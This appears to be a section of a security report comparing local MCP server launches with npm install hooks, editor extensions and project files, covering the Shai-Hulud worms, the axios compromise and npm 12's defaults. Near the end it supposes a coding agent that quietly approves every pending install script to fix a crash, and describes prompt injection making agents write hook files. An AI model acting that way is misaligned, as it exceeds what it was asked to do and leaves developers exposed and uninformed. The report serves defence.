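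When Corelight froze the package versions of one community server, 40 of the packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. James Lagermann, who ran the study, checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one. Few people who run a notes server on their laptop will do that. Pinning works best when someone, such as a company's security team or the maintainers of a curated catalogue, has the job of updating the pinned versions.

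### Waiting before an update

A waiting period is a compromise between installing every release immediately and staying on an old one. The installer ignores any release less than, say, seven days old, which gives others time to discover a malicious one. Zorz notes that a hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours before it is removed, so even a short wait would avoid many of these attacks.

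It would not have been enough for `postmark-mcp`. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. The table shows when a computer that updated automatically would have installed each release.

| Waiting period | `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 (malicious) | Git server 2026.10.28 (fix) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 September 2025 | 28 October 2026 |
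| 7 days | 24 September, two days before the record | 4 November |
| 14 days | Not installed, if the installer or user acts on the record | 11 November |

The longer wait stops the backdoor but leaves the Git flaw open for two weeks after attackers can read about it in the advisory. A sensible policy makes an exception for security fixes. It should rely on a person or a trusted vulnerability database to identify those fixes, since an attacker can describe any release as an urgent fix.

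The waiting period must also cover dependencies, because a rule that applied only to the server's own package would let an infected dependency through on the day of its release. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through package registries, infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. Waiting doesn't protect against malware that goes unnoticed, and a rarely used server may have nobody checking it.

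### Signed registries against the attacks on launch commands

Signed registries would help most against impostors and altered files. If a host accepted only packages with verified names, and showed those names clearly, a user looking for Postmark's server would have a reasonable chance of noticing that Postmark hadn't published an impostor package. If an attacker replaced a bundle on a download site, the client would reject the replacement because its hash wouldn't match.

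Registry checks work only if people install through the registry. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes two servers, reported in November, that claimed to check a user's points on cryptocurrency exchanges. Victims bypassed any registry checks by downloading them straight from GitHub, then added them to their configuration as the README instructed. In a test on Windows, the server began fetching malware about 18 seconds after it started, before the model had called any tool.

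Most of the attacks in OX's study don't involve a package from a registry. The attacker's command arrived through a form in Langflow, an edited request in Letta and a changed configuration file in Windsurf. In each case, the command could run a program already on the machine, such as `python`, with the attacker's code as an argument. That copy of `python` would be genuine, with a valid signature and provenance, but it would still run the attacker's code.

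A host would block these three attacks if it started only the exact commands in signed registry entries, and neither visitors nor the agent could add any. An unsigned list of complete commands would also block them. A signed registry does not protect against the mcp-remote flaw, because the victims were running a genuine copy of the program.

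## Comparison with package install hooks and editor plugins

Developer tools ran other people's code automatically long before MCP existed. Package managers run scripts during installation, and editors run commands that come with extensions or project folders. The most useful comparison is npm, the package manager for Node.js. Attackers have used its install hooks heavily, and in July 2026 its maintainers disabled most of them by default.

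### How install hooks run

An npm package can define three install hooks, `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, which run in that order. Each is a line of text in the package's `package.json` file, and npm passes that line to a shell. Suppose the notes database depends on a date library, which in turn depends on a small package with this entry:

```json
{
  "name": "tiny-helper",
  "version": "3.0.2",
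  "scripts": { "postinstall": "node setup.js" }
}
```

Before npm 12, anyone who installed the notes database also ran `setup.js` with their account's privileges. They hadn't chosen `tiny-helper` and had probably never heard of it. A large project can have hundreds of such indirect dependencies, and any of them could include a hook.

Most install hooks have a legitimate purpose. The database library `better-sqlite3` uses one to get code compiled for the user's processor, and testing tools such as Playwright have used them to download a browser. Removing all hooks would break these packages.

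A package install, like an MCP launch, can return an error after the damage is done. In the Shai-Hulud worm's November 2025 attack, the malicious `preinstall` script ran even when the installation failed, according to IT Voice's *Shai-Hulud 2.0*.

### The Shai-Hulud worms and the axios compromise

The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 and infected over 500 npm packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). It searched each machine for credentials. If it found a developer's npm login, it added its code to that developer's other packages and published them, which infected the next group of users.

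A second version of the worm followed on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports 796 infected packages across 1,092 versions, with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total. The worm could infect up to 100 packages per victim by adding a `preinstall` script to each. If it found no credentials and no way to spread, it tried to delete the user's home folder.

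The worm uploaded details of the machines it infected, so researchers could check how it got in. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) attributes 99% of the infections to the `preinstall` script. Only 23% were on developers' own machines, and most of the rest were on automated build systems. Two packages accounted for over 60% of infections.

The axios compromise of 31 March 2026 involved far fewer packages, but one of them was axios itself, a popular library for sending web requests. An attacker took over the lead maintainer's account and published malicious versions in two release lines, which normally have over 100 million and 83 million weekly downloads. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group with links to North Korea that steals for financial gain (*North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, 2026).

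The attacker added a dependency called `plain-crypto-js` to axios 1.14.1 without changing the axios source code, which never used it. The dependency's `postinstall` script downloaded a program for controlling the machine remotely. The script then deleted itself and replaced the dependency's `package.json` with a clean copy, so a developer who looked in the folder afterwards would have found no hook. The malicious versions were available for about three hours. Bugs limited what the attacker's program could do on Windows and Linux, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026).

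The maintainer had also installed something that looked routine. In a post-mortem that the security researcher Solar Designer (2026) copied to a mailing list, the maintainer describes an invitation from someone posing as a company's founder, followed by a convincing Slack workspace and then a video meeting. During the meeting, a message appeared saying that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The supposed update was malware that gave the attacker access to the npm account.

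### What npm 12 changed

npm 12 came out on 8 July 2026. It doesn't run a dependency's install hooks unless the project allows them. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, describes two related changes. npm now also refuses dependencies that come straight from a Git repository or from a web address, unless the user permits them. Git dependencies had been a way around earlier protections, because a settings file inside one could make npm run a different program in place of Git, even for users who had turned install scripts off.

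The new rule also covers packages that have no hook but contain a `binding.gyp` file. npm treats this file as a request to compile code, and attackers had already begun using it to avoid scanners that looked only for scripts, according to Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*.

A developer approves a script with the command `npm approve-scripts`, which records the decision in the project's `package.json`:

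```json
"allowScripts": {
  "better-sqlite3@12.4.1": true,
  "tiny-helper": false
}
```

By default, an approval applies to one exact version, so a new release needs a new approval. A refusal applies to every version. Developers can instead approve a package by name alone, but npm then runs the hooks of any future version, including one published by an attacker who has taken over the package.

npm skips unapproved scripts, prints a warning and finishes the installation. A stricter setting makes the installation fail instead. Gooding notes that the review command lists what each script would run, such as `node setup.js`, but not what `setup.js` does. A consent dialog that shows an `npx` command has much the same problem. The security company Checkmarx warns of approval fatigue.

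Robert explains in a blog post about the release that a project's own hooks still run because the rule doesn't cover them. A programmer who downloads a stranger's project and types `npm install` can therefore run the stranger's code. The project also includes the stranger's list of approvals.

Other package managers made this change earlier. pnpm stopped running dependencies' hooks by default in version 10, in January 2025. Since version 11, in April 2026, it has also ignored releases less than 24 hours old, a delay long enough to have avoided the malicious axios versions. Bun's package manager runs a dependency's hooks only if that dependency is on a trusted list.

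In April, Hirschberg used npm's install hooks as an example of a command in a file that nobody calls a vulnerability in itself. Three months later, npm's maintainers changed the default without having to decide whether the old behaviour was a vulnerability. The maintainers of the MCP SDKs wouldn't have to decide that either to adopt a safer default.

### Attacks since npm 12

npm 12 would have stopped the axios attack, because only the hook ever ran the malicious package. There are no good figures yet for how many infections the new default has prevented. Attackers have certainly not given up on npm, though.

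On 14 July, six days after the release of npm 12, an attacker published five malicious versions of four packages from AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. The versions had no install hooks, and their malicious code was in files that run when another program imports the package, so blocking hooks made no difference. Microsoft (2026) thinks the attacker did this deliberately to avoid security tools that look for hooks. The attacker may not have been responding to npm 12, since those tools and npm's older option for ignoring scripts were already reasons to avoid hooks.

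Import-time code runs on fewer machines than install hooks do. A specialist quoted by ReversingLabs points out that a hook runs on every machine that installs the package, even if nothing ever uses it, whereas code in the package itself runs only when a program loads it. The axios attack relied on an install hook. Without hooks, the attacker would have had to put malicious code where axios would load it, and reviewers might have noticed the change sooner.

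The next big attack used hooks again, when a worm called ChainDrop spread through npm on 4 August with a `preinstall` script. StepSecurity (2026) saw a surge of infected releases between 09:40 and 13:20 UTC, and Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) counts more than 400 packages. The count doesn't measure how many machines ran the script, but the worm needed stolen credentials to spread, so hooks were probably still running on quite a few developers' machines.

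One likely reason is that most people get npm with Node.js. When npm 12 came out, the two Node.js versions with long-term support, 24 and 26, didn't yet include it, and the npm team could only hope that the Node.js team would add it. A new default in an SDK would face the same delay.

A Databricks study of about 5,400 malicious npm packages published from December 2025 to October 2026 makes version-specific approvals look more important. Only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for over 99% of the recorded downloads, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. A download doesn't necessarily mean an infection, and the study covers months before and after the release of npm 12. But developers are likely to have already approved popular packages, and an approval that names version 12.4.1 prevents an attacker's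 12.4.2 from running its hook.

npm's maintainers are also making stolen credentials less useful. From about January 2027, access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish a package until a person approves it. This should slow down worms. It would not have prevented the AsyncAPI attack, in which the attacker published through the project's own automated release system.

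### What npm 12 changes for an MCP launch

`npx` is part of npm, so the new rule applies when a client uses it to start a local server. For the notes database, the steps are now:

```text
npx -y @example/notes-database

  download the package and its dependencies    happens
  run their install hooks                      blocked by default
  start the notes-database program             happens
  load the dependencies it uses                happens
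```

The third step is the purpose of the command. An attacker who publishes a malicious server doesn't need a hook, because the harmful code can go in the server itself, as it did with `postmark-mcp`. A server that depended on one of the infected AsyncAPI packages would have run the malicious code in the fourth step, probably before it answered the client's first message.

npm 12 still protects against dependencies that a server installs but never loads, such as `plain-crypto-js`. It should also stop the attack on OpenCode, in which a web page made npm install a package from the attacker's own address, provided the developer's computer has the new version of npm. Servers that start through `uvx` gain nothing, because npm's rules don't apply to Python packages.

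The rule can break honest servers too. If the notes database uses `better-sqlite3`, `npx` skips the hook that obtains the compiled code, and the installation appears to succeed. The server then crashes when it tries to load the library, and the user sees only a closed connection. A one-off `npx` command has no project file for storing approvals, so the user has to allow the hook in their personal npm settings or in the launch command:

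```json
"args": ["--allow-scripts=better-sqlite3", "-y",
         "@example/notes-database@2.1.0", "/home/ana/notes.db"]
```

Whoever writes the entry can therefore also grant the permission. npm has another option that allows every hook. npm strongly discourages using it, but a user whose server keeps crashing may well copy it from a forum post, and an attacker who controls the launch command can add it.

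According to its documentation, `npx` without `-y` normally asks before it downloads a package, but it assumes the answer is yes when standard input isn't a terminal. Standard input is never a terminal when a stdio client launches `npx`, so removing `-y` from the entry doesn't restore the prompt. Flowise's attempt to block `-y` probably achieved little for the same reason.

### Editor extensions and project files

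Editor extensions resemble MCP servers more closely than install hooks do, because they start whenever the editor needs them. VS Code extensions run with the user's privileges and normally update without asking. In November 2025, the Shai-Hulud attackers also stole AsyncAPI's key for Open VSX, a registry of extensions for editors compatible with VS Code. Wiz reports confirmed infections from a malicious AsyncAPI extension, which reached people through their editor rather than through a package they had chosen to install.

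Project folders can also contain commands. In VS Code, the file `.vscode/tasks.json` can define a task that runs silently when the folder opens. North Korean attackers have used such tasks against programmers in fake job interviews, according to Hirschberg. VS Code runs them only after the user marks the folder as trusted, but a job candidate asked to work on the project will probably do that. Trust applies to the folder rather than to a particular command, so a later change to the task doesn't trigger another prompt. Hirschberg rates this approval step as medium.

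A development container runs a project's tools inside a container. Its configuration file can include an `initializeCommand`, which runs on the user's computer, outside the container. Hirschberg rates its approval step "None", on the grounds that opening the folder is enough to run the command. That seems too harsh for VS Code, which normally offers to reopen the folder in a container and waits for the user to accept. However, a user who agrees to use a container has little reason to expect a command to run outside it.

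Hirschberg gives the same rating to Docker's command-line plugins. Docker runs any suitably named program in `~/.docker/cli-plugins/` as a subcommand, without prompting the user. But a downloaded project can't put a file there by itself. Some other program has to do it, and a program that can write there could usually alter the user's shell startup file instead. The missing prompt is therefore less serious than it is for a file that comes with a project.

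Git hooks have similar protection because an ordinary clone (a copy of a repository made with Git) doesn't include them. An attacker needs a flaw in Git or another program that writes the hook. Hirschberg's example omits this step and assumes that a developer who has just cloned a repository already has a hook waiting to run. Hirschberg's "weak" rating for npm is out of date, at least for people who have npm 12.

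The closest relative of an MCP entry is Jupyter's `kernel.json`. Jupyter is a tool for running code in notebooks, and a kernel is the program that executes the code:

```json
{
  "argv": ["/opt/analysis/bin/python", "-m", "ipykernel_launcher",
           "-f", "{connection_file}"],
  "display_name": "Analysis",
  "env": { "DATA_KEY": "..." }
}
```

Like an MCP entry, a Jupyter kernel spec (a format from around 2015) contains a program, its arguments and its environment variables. Jupyter starts the program without checking that it is a kernel. An MCP entry in a project folder contains the command itself, but a notebook contains only the name of its kernel, which makes notebooks safer to share. A stranger's notebook can select only a kernel that the user has already installed, though the code in the notebook can still do harm if the user runs it.

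### Install hooks, extensions and MCP launches side by side

| | Install hook (npm 12) | VS Code extension | Local MCP server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the code? | Installing a package that has a hook, or one that depends on it | Starting the editor, or an event such as opening a certain type of file | Opening the host or connecting to the server |
| How often does it run? | Once per installation or rebuild | In each session that needs it | At every start, including restarts and some version probes |
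| Who approves it? | The project's developers; before npm 12, nobody had to | The user who installs the extension | Usually the user, but this depends on the host |
| What are its privileges? | Those of the user's account | Those of the user's account | Those of the user's account, unless a sandbox limits them |
| Does an update ask again? | Yes, unless the approval covers the name alone | Normally no | Not for a new release of an unpinned package; some hosts ask if the entry changes |
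| Does a failure undo anything? | No | No | No |

Install hooks now have the best approval rule of the three, at least in principle, because each new version needs new approval. Blocking hooks by default works for npm because developers can do without most of them, but nobody can use an extension or an MCP server without running its code.

### What AI agents add

Most of the risks in the table existed before AI agents. The biggest difference is that an agent can write the files itself. An attacker used to need write access to a repository, or a way to make the victim open a new one, to get a folder-open task onto the victim's computer. Now a prompt injection may be enough, as in the Windsurf case. The agent can also write to places that a downloaded project can't reach by itself, such as Git's hooks folder or Docker's plugin folder.

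npm's approvals have the same weakness, since they are in `package.json`, a file that coding agents edit all the time. This could go wrong without an attacker's instructions. Suppose an agent sees that a program has crashed because npm skipped a hook. The quickest repair is `npm approve-scripts --all`, which approves every waiting script in the project. The program works again, and the developer may never learn that the agent approved a dozen other scripts along with the one it needed.

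Malware also targets agents' configuration files. The ChainDrop worm added start hooks to the `.claude/` and `.vscode/` folders of repositories, which would run its code when a developer or a coding agent opened a copy, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026). The worm could therefore spread to a colleague who had never installed an infected package, and deleting the package wouldn't remove the hooks. The malware in the AsyncAPI packages also included a module for poisoning AI tools, but the attacker had left it switched off.

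Repeated launches also increase the chance of running a bad release. The malicious axios versions were available for about 3 of the 168 hours in a week. Suppose a launch command downloads the newest release each time, and its *n* starts are spread randomly over the week. The chance that at least one start falls within those three hours is:

```text
1 - (1 - 3/168)^n
```

| Downloads in the week | Chance of getting the malicious release |
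| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 8.6% |
| 19 | 29% |
| 162 | 95% |

The last two rows use Corelight's counts of 19 cached builds and 162 starts for one server, so that server's chance would have been nearer 29% than 95%. Real starts also cluster in working hours, while the axios attack took place at night in Europe and in the evening in much of America.

A developer who installs packages once a week is in the first row of the table. A user whose assistant fetches the newest version of a server every time it opens is further down, even though the user hasn't chosen to install anything since the first day. If the launch command runs a copy already on the disk, only the original download counts, however often the assistant starts the server.
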